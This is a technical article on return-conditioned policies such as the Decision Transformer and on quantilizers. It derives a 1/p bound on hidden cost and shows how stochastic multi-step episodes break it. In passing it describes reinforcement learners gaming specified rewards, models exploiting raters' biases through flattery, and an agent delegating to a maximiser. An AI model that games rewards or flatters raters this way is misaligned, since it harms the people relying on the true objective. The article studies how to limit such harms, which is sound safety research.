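# Likelihood-ratio cost bounds for return-conditioned policies, and how learning error breaks them

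## Return-conditioned policies and the costs they may hide

A return-conditioned policy is a decision-making model trained on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the score that the behaviour earned. When it acts, it takes a desired score as an input. Given "100 points", it is meant to act as people did in the recorded games where they went on to score 100. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which numerical rewards define the task, but its training is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns only to predict the next action in the log.

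Return-conditioned policies are of interest partly for safety. A score rarely measures everything people care about, so a system that searches freely for the highest score may reach it in a way that causes harm the score doesn't count. A model that copies high scorers should stay closer to what people have already done. If it copies them exactly, no action can become more than 1/p times as likely as it was in the records, where p is the share of records that meet the requested score. But a trained model may be far from copying exactly, and then this bound may not hold.

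### Episodes, returns and demonstrators

An episode is one complete run at a task, such as a game of pinball or a single delivery. At each step t the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, which is just a number. The return of the episode, written g, is the sum of all its rewards:

g = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H, for an episode of H steps.

The return-to-go at step t is the part of that sum still to come, r_t + … + r_H. It differs from the full sum only by the rewards already received, so an agent that remembers its past rewards can compute either from the other.

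The demonstrators, who produced the log, may be people, a scripted program, an earlier version of the same model, or a mixture. Their policy, β(a|s), gives the probability that they take action a in state s. With a mixture, the current screen alone does not determine these probabilities, because a player's earlier moves are evidence about which player it is, and so about its next move. As Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, the remedy is to include the whole history of the episode so far in the state, and transformers (the neural networks behind current language models) can take in long histories.

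The learner works from the log alone and tries nothing out in the world while it trains. Researchers call this setting offline reinforcement learning.

### Training on hindsight, acting on request

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote the procedure down in a general form that covers most versions of it. Training minimises

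L(π) = − Σ log π(a_t | s_t, g),

where the sum runs over every step of every logged episode and g is the return of the episode that the step belongs to. For each step the model receives the state and the return, spreads its probability over the possible actions, and incurs a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the action the demonstrator really took. Probability 1 costs nothing, probability 1/2 costs about 0.7, and probability 1/100 costs about 4.6.

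The return is known only after a game ends, when the trainer attaches the final score to every move, including the first. The loss does not favour high returns, so a low-scoring episode trains the model as much as a high-scoring one, by showing what players do when they go on to score badly.

The preference for high scores enters only when the policy acts. Someone picks a function f that supplies a number for each state, and the policy acts by

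π_f(a|s) = π(a | s, f(s)).

The number is the target return, also called the return token, and it replaces the logged return used in training. Usually f starts at a constant and falls by whatever reward the agent collects. An agent with a target of 100 that earns 3 on its first step continues with a target of 97. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) still uses the same conditional model and the same kind of function f.

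The idea of conditioning a policy on return goes back to upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber (2019) named in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. In this approach, rewards are inputs that define the task instead of quantities to predict. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a working algorithm whose agents follow commands to obtain a given amount of reward in a given time.

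### The Decision Transformer

The best-known return-conditioned policy is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which is built on the architecture of the GPT language models. It treats an episode as a sequence of tokens, the units such a network reads. Each step contributes a return-to-go token, a state token and an action token, in that order. The network reads the last K steps, or 3K tokens, and at each state token it predicts the next action from that token and the ones before it. In the experiments on Atari video games, K was 30, except for Pong, where it was 50.

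When the actions form a finite list, such as the buttons of a game controller, the Decision Transformer trains on the loss above. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, Chen and colleagues used the squared error between the predicted and logged actions. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the demonstrators' actions, which can be an action that no demonstrator took. The formulas below describe the finite-action version, which learns probabilities.

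A toy problem in the paper shows how a model can learn expert behaviour from a log that contains no expert. The task is to find the shortest path to a goal in a network of nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. The log contains only random walks, a few of which reach the goal quickly by luck and so have the highest returns. The model produces shortest paths when it is conditioned on those returns.

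The transformer is optional. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Emmons and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a small multilayer perceptron, about the simplest kind of neural network, that predicts the action from the current state and the desired return-to-go. All the variants make this conditional prediction, and the same mathematics applies to each.

### What unlimited data would teach

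Suppose the log were endless and the model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Take all the logged steps that share one state s and one return g. Among them, action a turns up with frequency P(a|s,g), where P stands for probabilities under the demonstrators' behaviour. The average penalty on these steps is then

− Σ_a P(a|s,g) log π(a|s,g).

This quantity splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the demonstrators' actions, their inherent unpredictability, which the model cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(a|s,g) and π(a|s,g), a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. So the loss is lowest when π(a|s,g) = P(a|s,g), and Bayes' rule rewrites the right-hand side:

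π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

Here P(g|s,a) is the probability that an episode ends with return g after the demonstrators take action a in state s, and P(g|s) is the same probability without fixing the action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues interpret the result as a reweighting of the demonstrators' behaviour. If return g is twice as likely after an action as it is on average in that state, the policy takes the action twice as often as the demonstrators did. The policy never takes an action that the demonstrators never took, whatever return it might have earned.

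The factor P(g|s,a)/P(g|s) is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an action or episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the demonstrators' policy. Return coverage is the lowest value of the denominator, which is the probability of the target return in a given situation in the logged data. Where this probability is close to zero, the model has very few examples from which to learn what the formula prescribes.

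Reweighting can change a policy only slightly. Russo gives the example of a machine with two levers, where the first succeeds 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, and the demonstrators pull each equally often. Conditioning on success gives the better lever a probability of 0.5 × 0.505 / 0.5 = 50.5%, so the likelihood ratios are 0.99 and 1.01. The success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%, whereas a learner that compared the two levers would always pull the second and succeed 50.5% of the time.

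He proves that a small change in the policy always goes with a small gain, and a small gain with a small change. When the policy is conditioned exactly on a yes-or-no success, the expected gain from following it for one step, as a fraction of the old success rate, equals the variance of the likelihood ratio under the demonstrators' policy. In the lever example, both are 0.0001. Such a policy improves by departing from the demonstrators, so a large gain in return requires some large likelihood ratios, which give the same boost to anything else that accompanies the favoured actions.

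### Hidden cost, and the quantilizer

A hidden cost is a harm that the return does not measure, expressed as a number, zero or greater, for an action or an episode. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on safer agents, gives the example of a system that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. In this example, the return is the money won and the hidden cost is the crash.

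*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an example from the Atari game Video Pinball. A player can score many points by trapping the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Suppose the designer wants high scores without this trick. Carey models this preference as a penalty for every moment the ball spends between the bumpers, and gives the learning agent only the in-game score. He calls the part of the objective that the agent doesn't see the implicit reward. When the implicit reward can only be zero or negative, as here, the hidden cost is the implicit reward with its sign reversed.

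The base cost is the expected hidden cost of the demonstrators' own policy. It is rarely zero, since people cut corners, but there is reason to hope it is small. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on agents of the Decision Transformer type, describes hypothetical human players who never knock over a vase because they know that nobody likes broken vases. Broken vases don't affect the score, but the data still reflect the players' care to avoid them, so a model trained on that data is unlikely to start breaking things.

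The conditioning event E is the condition the target sets, such as "return at least 100", and p is the share of the demonstrators' episodes that meet it. Russo notes that a common method counts every episode above a threshold as a success, while the Decision Transformer conditions on the return equalling a stated value. A return of exactly 100 is a narrower event than a return of at least 100, so its p is smaller.

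Taylor's quantilizer is the clearest form of the idea of limiting hidden cost by staying near a trusted distribution. It ranks the actions in that distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an ordinary maximiser that chooses only among actions the distribution contains. In Carey's version the trusted distribution is a set of human demonstrations, and a 0.1-quantilizer copies the highest-scoring tenth.

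Return conditioning can produce something close to a quantilizer. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a fixed target return such as 100 gives something like a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result. A target set at a high percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, gives a quantilizer. A comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls the construction trivial once the data include rewards, since one can condition on the top 5% of them. The main difference is that Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, whereas return conditioning selects episodes by the return they earned, which depends partly on luck.

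Chen and colleagues in effect tested the resemblance with percentile behaviour cloning, which trains a plain imitator on only the top X% of logged steps, ordered by episode return. One log recorded an agent's training up to a medium level of skill on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On a scale where an expert scores 100, an imitator of the whole log scored 4.3 and an imitator of the top 10% scored 40.8. The Decision Transformer, which trained on the whole log and was then given a high target return, scored 36.6. In most of the tasks, it was competitive with the best choice of X. This suggests that a model trained on all the data can score about as well as one trained only on the successful part. However, equal scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour, especially when the behaviour is too rare to change the average much.

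### An invented log

A log of this kind can contain rare, harmful behaviour. In an invented example, a log covers 100,000 shifts in which human operators steer a warehouse robot by remote control. Each shift is an episode, its return is the number of parcels moved, and the target is a return of at least 100. Most shifts are ordinary and seldom reach the target, while skilled shifts reach it about 40% of the time. In 100 shifts, the operator takes a shortcut through an aisle where people walk. These shifts always reach the target, but each use of the shortcut has a hidden cost of 1,000 units.

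| Kind of episode | Episodes | Reach the target | Hidden cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Skilled | 9,900 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 on average |

The conditioning event is "reaches the target", and 5,000 of the 100,000 episodes meet it, so p = 5%. The base cost is 100 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 1 unit per episode. For simplicity, we assume the operator chooses one of the three ways of working at the start of the shift and sticks to it. The whole episode is then a single action, so the reweighting formula applies directly. We also assume the model's only input is whether the shift should reach the target.

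The model's training data does not include the last column of the table. A shortcut shift that moves 100 parcels has the same label as a skilled shift that moves 100 parcels, so the model is trained to imitate both as successes. The operators took the shortcut once in every 1,000 shifts. How much more often does a policy take it when conditioned on reaching the target?

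## The 1/p bound under exact conditioning

Of the 5,000 shifts that reached the target, 100 used the shortcut. A policy conditioned exactly on reaching the target reproduces this mix, so it takes the shortcut 2% of the time, 20 times the operators' logged rate of 0.1%.

| Kind of episode | Share of all shifts | Share of shifts that reach the target | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 18% | 0.2 |
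| Skilled | 9.9% | 80% | 8.1 |
| Shortcut | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

Expected hidden cost rises from 1 unit per shift to 2% × 1,000 = 20 units. This 20-fold increase is the largest possible under the bound, since 1/p = 1/0.05 = 20.

The policy also reaches the target in 18% × 1% + 80% × 40.4% + 2% × 100% = 34.5% of shifts, up from 5%. It still misses most of the time because it can copy how the successful shifts were worked but not the luck that helped some of them succeed. Of the 5,000 successes, 900 were ordinary shifts that happened to go well.

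### The proof

Let x be what the policy chooses, such as one of the three ways of working, and let c(x) be the hidden cost to expect from it. As before, P refers to the demonstrators' behaviour, and 𝔼 is the average under it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of x among the successes, and since P(E|x) is a probability and can't exceed 1,

P(x|E) = P(x) · P(E|x) / p ≤ P(x) / p.

Multiplying both sides by c(x), which is never negative, and summing over every x gives

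𝔼[c|E] ≤ 𝔼[c] / p.

The proof assumes only that c is non-negative, so the bound holds for every hidden cost at once, including harms that nobody has thought of. The bound's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list what might go wrong. If c(x) is the probability of some accident after x, the bound also limits the overall chance of that accident under the conditioned policy. When p is 5%, a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrators can rise to at most 20 in a million.

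Keeping the factor P(E|x) gives the exact cost:

𝔼[c|E] = 𝔼[c · P(E|x)] / p.

Conditioning multiplies hidden cost by φ/p, where φ = 𝔼[c · P(E|x)] / 𝔼[c]. In the warehouse, φ is the share of all hidden cost that operators incurred in shifts that reached the target. Every shortcut shift reached it, so φ = 1 and the bound is tight. If only 50 of the 100 shortcut shifts had reached the target, φ would be 1/2, p would be 4.95%, and conditioning would raise hidden cost about tenfold.

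When harm is independent of success, φ = p and conditioning does not raise the cost. A battery that leaks in one shift in 1,000, whatever the operator does, leaks just as often under the conditioned policy. Some harms hinder success, such as toppling a rack and losing the rest of the shift to the clean-up, and conditioning makes these rarer. But the harms that most worry designers help the score, and for these φ is close to 1.

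The bound depends only on the size of E, not on where E lies. Suppose all the shortcut shifts moved at least 110 parcels and no other shift did. Conditioning on "between 100 and 109 parcels" then leaves 4,900 shifts, none of them harmful, and hidden cost drops to zero. The bound would still allow a factor of 20.4. Aiming for a band just below the top can therefore help when the designer suspects that the best scores are illegitimate, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, because the harmful shifts could just as easily lie inside the band.

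The bound also doesn't help when only harmful episodes can reach the target. If the target is 110 parcels in the same log, p falls to 0.1%, the policy takes the shortcut on every shift, and the expected cost is 1,000. This is within the limit of 1,000 times the base cost, but no shift can cost more than that anyway. The bound is informative only when p is larger than the base cost divided by the worst possible cost.

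### Distance from the demonstrators

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditioned episodes and the demonstrators' episodes has a simple value. Let x now be the complete record of an episode, including its return. Each record either meets the condition or doesn't, so P(E|x) is 1 or 0, and every successful episode becomes exactly 1/p times as likely. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the conditioned episodes:

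KL(P(·|E) ‖ P) = Σ P(x|E) log(1/p) = log(1/p).

With p = 5%, this is log 20, about 3.00 nats or 4.3 bits. Counting only the choice among the three ways of working, the divergence is 1.44 nats. The rest comes from which shifts happened to succeed, which no choice of method controls.

Conditioning is also the smallest change, by this measure, that makes the target certain. For any distribution Q that contains only episodes in E,

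KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(·|E)) + log(1/p).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is the conditioned distribution itself.

However, limiting the divergence does not limit likelihood ratios, because the divergence is an average and can stay small while one rare action becomes far more common. For example, a policy could use the shortcut on half of all shifts and otherwise behave as the operators did. Its divergence from the operators would be 0.5 × log 500 + 0.5 × log 0.5005, or about 2.76, which is less than log 20. Yet the shortcut would be 500 times as likely, and expected hidden cost would be 500 instead of 20.

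This matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to tune language models towards answers that people rate highly, usually includes a penalty on the divergence to keep the model near its starting point. The penalty discourages large departures on average, which is weaker protection than the 1/p bound.

### Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers

Taylor proved the same kind of bound for quantilizers. In Carey's formulation, a q-quantilizer gives every action above the cut-off its trusted probability divided by q, gives the action at the cut-off the remaining probability, and gives actions below it none. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the cost bound follows as before. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer,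 where the factor is 100.

Her second result is that no other policy does better under such a limit. Suppose the designer requires the expected hidden cost to stay within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. Then no action can have a likelihood ratio above 1/q. Suppose some action a* did, and let the cost be 1/D(a*) for a* and zero for every other action, where D(a*) is the trusted probability of a*. The base cost is then 1, and the policy's expected cost equals the likelihood ratio of a*, which exceeds the limit.

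So the probability of each action a is at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Carey points out that if a strategy ever takes an action that the demonstrators never take, its worst-case loss is unlimited, because that action may do any amount of harm without affecting the base cost. When actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrators, so any algorithm that settles on one action has unlimited worst-case loss. This includes the common kind that maximises a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations, and the version of the Decision Transformer that outputs one averaged action.

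### Expected utility and realised return

An exactly conditioned policy also keeps every likelihood ratio within the 1/p bound, so by Taylor's optimality result, its expected utility can't be higher than that of a quantilizer with q = p, and it is usually lower. In the warehouse, let utility be 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it. A quantilizer ranks the shortcut first (100% success), skilled work second (40.4%) and ordinary work last (1%). With q = 5%, it selects from all of the shortcut's 0.1% and 4.9 percentage points of skilled work.

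| Policy | Takes the shortcut | Reaches the target | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.1% | 5% | 1 |
| Conditioned, p = 5% | 2% | 34.5% | 20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1% | 41.0% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 5% | 2% | 41.6% | 20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 46.4% | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

The 5% quantilizer and the conditioned policy have the same hidden cost, but the quantilizer reaches the target more often. The conditioned policy does ordinary work on 18% of its shifts because ordinary work sometimes succeeded by luck in the log, whereas the quantilizer never does ordinary work.

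If each action's return were deterministic, conditioning on returns above a threshold would select the top p fraction of the distribution, just as a quantilizer with q = p does. The two could differ only on ties, since a threshold includes all the actions with the same return or none of them, while a quantilizer can include some.

In practice, the difference is often smaller than the definitions suggest. Carey's version copies the highest-scoring demonstrations, which amounts to conditioning on a threshold and favors lucky outcomes in the same way. Its designer also doesn't have to estimate the expected utility of each action. GreaterWrong's entry *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, although Carey's version is simple enough to build.

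Developers can apply return conditioning to language models by using people's ratings of texts as the return and requesting a high rating. If the rating is high but human writers still regularly earn it, p is moderate, and the model samples from the kinds of writing that usually earn it, much as a quantilizer would. Reinforcement learning that pushes for the highest possible rating is more likely to exploit the raters' biases. Conditioning doesn't remove this problem, because some highly rated answers in the data earned their rating by flattery, and their share probably grows as the requested rating rises.

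The table also shows why choosing q is hard. Going from 10% to 5% raises the success rate by less than one percentage point and doubles the hidden cost, but someone who sees only the success rate would have no reason to stop. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls the risk level a knob, which for a return-conditioned policy is the target return. Turning the knob appears to improve performance while the risk increases, until a failure that may be sudden.

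### Why a continuous return needs a bin

So far, the return has been a count of parcels, so a return of exactly 100 has positive probability. If the return is continuous, such as the weight moved in a shift, the probability of moving exactly 10 tonnes is zero, so p = 0 and 1/p is undefined.

Bayes' rule still works with probability densities, but the proof of the bound fails because it relies on P(E|x) being at most 1, and a density can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that ordinary and skilled shifts near 10 tonnes are spread evenly, with 1% of all shifts per tonne, and that all the shortcut shifts end within a window 0.01 tonnes wide around 10. The shortcut shifts are 0.1% of the log, so their density inside the window is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 per tonne, compared with 0.01 for the other shifts. A policy conditioned on exactly 10 tonnes therefore takes the shortcut 0.1/0.11 = 91% of the time, about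 909 times as often as the operators did.

Conditioning on a bin restores the bound. The event "between 9 and 11 tonnes" covers the 0.1% of all shifts that are shortcuts and another 2% that are of the other two kinds, so p = 2.1%. The shortcut then becomes 1/0.021, or about 48, times as likely. Conditioning on a threshold such as "at least 10 tonnes" also restores the bound.

Real logs store returns with finitely many digits, so every label has some small nonzero p. The resulting 1/p bound is of little use, because a trained network also blends nearby returns together, over a range that nobody sets or measures. A designer who wants to state a bound should therefore label episodes by return bin or threshold before training, and can then count p from the log.

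### What the hidden cost has to be like

The proof assumed that hidden cost is never negative, so the return may leave out harms but not benefits. Carey works out what happens without this assumption. He calls the demonstrations k-adequate if their average implicit reward (hidden benefits minus hidden harms) is at least −k. In the warehouse, k = 1. If the implicit reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer's expected implicit reward is at least −k/q, which is Taylor's bound again.

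Now suppose the implicit reward can be positive, up to a ceiling b. The trick is to measure how far each action falls short of the ceiling. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + b under the demonstrators, so the usual argument multiplies it by at most 1/q. Taking the ceiling back off gives a worst-case loss of

(k + b)/q − b = k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 5%, the loss is at most 20 when b = 0 and at most 210 when b = 10. The calculation uses only the bound on the likelihood ratio, so it also holds for exact conditioning, with p in place of q.

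The bound weakens so quickly because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose operators also tidy the aisles on ordinary shifts, a hidden benefit worth 10 units per shift. Their average implicit reward is then 0.9 × 10 − 1 = +8, which looks reassuring. The conditioned policy takes the shortcut more often and works ordinary shifts only 18% of the time, so it loses most of the tidying benefit and its average is 0.18 × 10 − 20 = −18.2.

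Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unbounded, only an exact copy of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than they did and another less often, and the implicit reward can assign a harm to the first and a compensating benefit to the second. If harms are bounded but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain optimisation, and nothing in between improves on both. So the 1/p bound is a reason to prefer moderate conditioning only for tasks where the likely surprises are bad.

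Even a valid base cost can be too large to be useful. MIRI mentions that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good through distant side effects and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The demonstrators' net effect is zero, but their base cost is 500 because it counts only the harm. If the 5% of actions that a policy favours all happen to be harmful, it does 1,000 units of harm per action. The bound is 500/0.05 = 10,000, which is uninformative because no action in this example does more than 1,000 units of harm.

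The base cost must also be finite, and the designer needs some idea of its size. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of how to estimate it and where a trusted distribution comes from. A log can easily give a misleading estimate of the base cost. An accident that costs a billion units and happens once in a million shifts adds 1,000 units to the base cost of every shift, but a log of 100,000 shifts has a 90% chance of containing no such accident. How far to trust the distribution depends on who the demonstrators were and how they behaved. The distribution also needs some variety, because if a person always does the same thing in a given situation, conditioning can't select a different action.

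An agent that only wants a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if building one is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. The bound limits how much more likely such delegation is than under the trusted distribution, but the cost of delegating has to include everything the new system goes on to do. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to pass on its restraint to the agents it builds.

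Carey's experiments are a modest test of the theory. He used Video Pinball, Mountain Car and Hopper. In Mountain Car, the explicit reward was for how far right the car was, and the real aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was explicitly rewarded for leaning forward, and the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. Reinforcement learning exploited the explicit reward in all three, and the quantilizers got better true scores.

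The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the strictest one on Hopper, with q = 0.01, was clearly better, and those on Mountain Car and Video Pinball were somewhat worse. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the implicit reward is never positive. The worse result there doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits losses but doesn't promise gains. Carey also notes that the real quantilizers had only samples from the trusted distribution and only approximated the theoretical one. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

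### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimiser?

One objection to quantilizers is that they only limit how much information an optimiser can output. On this view, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) performs about as well at any goal as a perfect optimiser limited to n bits of output. The warehouse policy with p = 5% would correspond to an optimiser with 4.3 bits, enough to choose among 20 options.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strategies of at most n bits, so under a uniform distribution over them the best one makes up more than a 2^(−(n+1)) share. A quantilizer that samples from the top 2^(−(n+1)) must therefore choose it or one that does equally well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a fixed list of strategies drawn from the trusted distribution. One of the first 2^n or so will almost certainly be in the top 2^(−n), allowing for a small constant factor, and an optimiser can identify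 it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. According to this objection, quantilizing is no better than containing a powerful system by restricting its output, an older idea that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of extra bits, and each extra bit doubles 1/q. A gap of ten bits is negligible in a long message, but it multiplies the hidden cost that the bound permits by about 1,000.

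The objection also leaves out what the bits select from. Twenty short computer programs might well include a disastrous one, but 20 shifts drawn at random from the log almost never include the shortcut. An optimiser that picks the best of N independent draws from the trusted distribution can choose x only if x is among the draws, which has probability at most N · P(x). This is the same kind of limit as a quantilizer's, with N in place of 1/q. So a small number of bits is safe when the options come from a trusted source, and the equivalence gives no reason to think that a quantilizer over human behaviour is as risky as a short message from an unrestricted optimiser.

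The objection is correct that safety here comes from weak selection. With q at one in a million, the selection amounts to 20 bits, and the bound allows hidden cost to rise a millionfold. Small selections can also add up. An agent that makes a 4.3-bit choice at each of 50 steps makes 216 bits of choices over the episode, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

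## When the bound holds over a whole episode

The proof of the 1/p bound treated each shift as a single choice, but a return-conditioned policy chooses again at every step, after seeing the result of its last action. Because chance events occur between these choices, the bound may fail for the whole episode even with perfect learning.

### The product over steps

Let h_t be the history at step t, meaning everything the agent has seen and done up to its t-th choice. By the reweighting formula, a perfectly trained policy takes action a_t with probability

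π(a_t|h_t) = β(a_t|h_t) · P(E|h_t, a_t) / P(E|h_t).

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. The responses follow the same laws whoever is acting, so they cancel when we divide the policy's probability by the demonstrators'. The episode's likelihood ratio is therefore

W = ∏_t P(E|h_t, a_t) / P(E|h_t).

Pairing the numerator of each step with the denominator of the next gives

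W = 1/P(E|h_1) × [P(E|h_1, a_1)/P(E|h_2)] × … × [P(E|h_{H−1}, a_{H−1})/P(E|h_H)] × P(E|h_H, a_H).

If every episode starts in the same situation, the first term is 1/p. The last term is a probability, so it is at most 1. Each bracket compares the chance of success just after an action with the chance after the environment responds.

In a deterministic world, the action determines the response, so the response adds no information. Every bracket equals 1 and the product telescopes, so W is 1/p for an episode that meets the condition and 0 for any other. The policy then reproduces the successful episodes in their logged proportions, and the bound on hidden cost holds for the whole episode, regardless of its length.

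When the response is partly chance, a bracket is above 1 after bad luck and below 1 after good luck. Bad luck is rare in the log's successful episodes because it usually prevented success. The policy has bad luck at the ordinary rate, and then acts like the few demonstrators who succeeded despite it. A random starting situation has the same effect, because the first term becomes 1/P(E|h_1), which is larger than 1/p for an unlucky start.

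### A two-step gamble

In an invented example, an episode has two steps, and at each step the demonstrators gamble 10% of the time and otherwise hold. A gamble wins half the time, and the target is at least one win. A demonstrator wins at each step with probability 5%, so the probability of reaching the target is p = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and the bound is 1/p ≈ 10.3.

After a gamble at the first step, the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%. The conditioned policy therefore gambles at the first step with probability 0.1 × 0.525/0.0975 = 53.8%. If it has no win by the second step, it always gambles, because nobody in the log succeeded from there without gambling. If it has already won, success is guaranteed, so it gambles 10% of the time, as the demonstrators did.

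| Path | Demonstrators | Successful episodes in the log | Conditioned policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, win, gamble | 0.5% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 5.4 |
| Gamble, win, hold | 4.5% | 46.2% | 24.2% | 5.4 |
| Gamble, lose, gamble | 0.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% | 53.8 |
| Gamble, lose, hold | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Hold, gamble | 9% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 5.1 |
| Hold, hold | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

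The path "gamble, lose, gamble" becomes 54 times as likely, more than five times the limit. The formula gives the same number when we multiply 1/p, which is 10.26, by the bracket for the loss, 0.525/0.05 = 10.5, and by the last gamble's 0.5 chance of winning. There is no learning error here, because the policy has exactly the right probabilities at each step.

Suppose gambling after a loss has a hidden cost of 1,000 units. The base cost is 5 units, the bound allows 51, and the policy incurs 269. The bound is therefore no longer guaranteed for every hidden cost, though many ordinary costs would still obey it. For example, a hidden cost attached to every gamble would rise only 6.5-fold, well inside the limit.

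No function of p limits how far the likelihood ratio can exceed the bound. In another invented warehouse, the conveyor breaks down partway through half of all shifts. When it keeps running, every operator reaches the target. When it breaks, only operators who take the shortcut through the aisle reach the target, and they do so in one broken-conveyor shift out of 10,000. A log of 100,000 shifts contains about 50,005 successes, so p is just over 50% and the bound allows at most a doubling. The conditioned policy takes the shortcut every time the conveyor breaks, so the shortcut's share of all shifts rises from 0.005% to 50%, a factor of 10,000.

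A designer who counts p only once, at the start of the episode, can get a reassuring number that means very little. Tracking P(E|h_t) throughout the episode is more informative. In the broken-conveyor shifts, this probability drops to 0.01%, which is when the policy becomes extreme.

### A fresh choice at every step

The target can be lowered when returns that meet it become rare, for example by conditioning each step on the top fraction p of the returns that demonstrators went on to get from the current situation. Each action's likelihood ratio is then at most 1/p. But because the condition changes at every step, the per-step ratios no longer telescope, and the likelihood ratio of a T-step path can reach (1/p)^T.

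An ordinary quantilizer has the same problem if it chooses separately at each step. Suppose human traders take a very aggressive position on 10% of days, and this position has the highest expected profit. It does no harm on any one day, but 20 such days in a row crash the market. If the traders' days are independent, the probability that they take the position on 20 given days in a row is 10^−20. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each morning takes it every day and is certain to crash the market, even though each day's choice is one a human might well have made.

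Taylor's warning about repeated games, which MIRI reports, concerns this kind of case. If each day's cost depended only on that day's position, and one day's trading didn't change the next day's situation, each day's expected cost would rise at most tenfold, and so would the total. The factor of (1/p)^T applies to harms that need a particular combination of choices.

A return-conditioned policy usually subtracts each reward from its target as the reward arrives. This keeps the condition on the whole episode's return the same, which avoids this form of the problem. In a deterministic world, a single bound of 1/p on the likelihood ratio therefore covers the whole episode. Once the policy's actions have made success certain, P(E|h_t) is 1 and the policy goes back to plain imitation.

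### Choosing a whole policy once

The bound holds over a whole episode if the agent conditions on success only once, when choosing a complete plan. A plan is a rule that fixes the action after every possible history. Demonstrators who randomise at each step behave as if they drew a plan at random beforehand and followed it. By the single-decision proof, conditioning that draw on success makes no plan more than 1/p times as likely. The agent then follows its plan regardless of luck. An episode's probability is the average, over plans, of the chance that each plan leads to it, so no episode becomes more than 1/p times as likely either.

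In the two-step game, 1% of the demonstrators' plans gamble first and gamble again after a loss, and these succeed 75% of the time. Another 9% gamble first and stop after a loss, and 9% hold first and then gamble; both kinds succeed half the time. An agent that samples a whole plan conditioned on success chooses the first kind with probability 7.7%, so "gamble, lose, gamble" occurs in 3.8% of its episodes. This is 7.7 times as often as in the demonstrations, within the limit of 10.3. The agent succeeds in 51.9% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for the policy that conditions again at each step.

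Plans are awkward to work with because their number grows exponentially with the number of possible histories, and a log doesn't show what demonstrators would have done in situations that never arose. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses the computational problem. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The post treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty term in the reward function, and describes the result as essentially a generalisation of quantilization in repeated games where the costs are independent. It shows that the best policy under this restriction needs only the current state, and gives an algorithm that finds this policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

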